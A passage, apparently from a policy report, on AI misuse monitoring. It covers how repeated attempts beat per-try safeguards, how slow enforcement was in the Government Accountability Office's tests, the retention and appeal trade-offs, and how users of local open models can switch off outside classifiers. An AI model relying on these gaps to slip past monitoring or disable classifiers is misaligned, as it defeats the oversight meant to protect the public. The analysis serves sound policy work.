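Without monitoring, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 87%. How much monitoring helps depends on how quickly it leads to action, and the one suspension in the Government Accountability Office's tests came after the investigators had finished.

Companies also have to decide how much of their users' conversations to examine and how long to keep them. Novelists, safety researchers and people in distress can all use a model in ways that look alarming, so a company that closes accounts automatically needs to give them a way to appeal. When people run open models on their own computers, there is no account to monitor and they can switch off any classifier outside the model, so the only safeguards left are those trained into the model.
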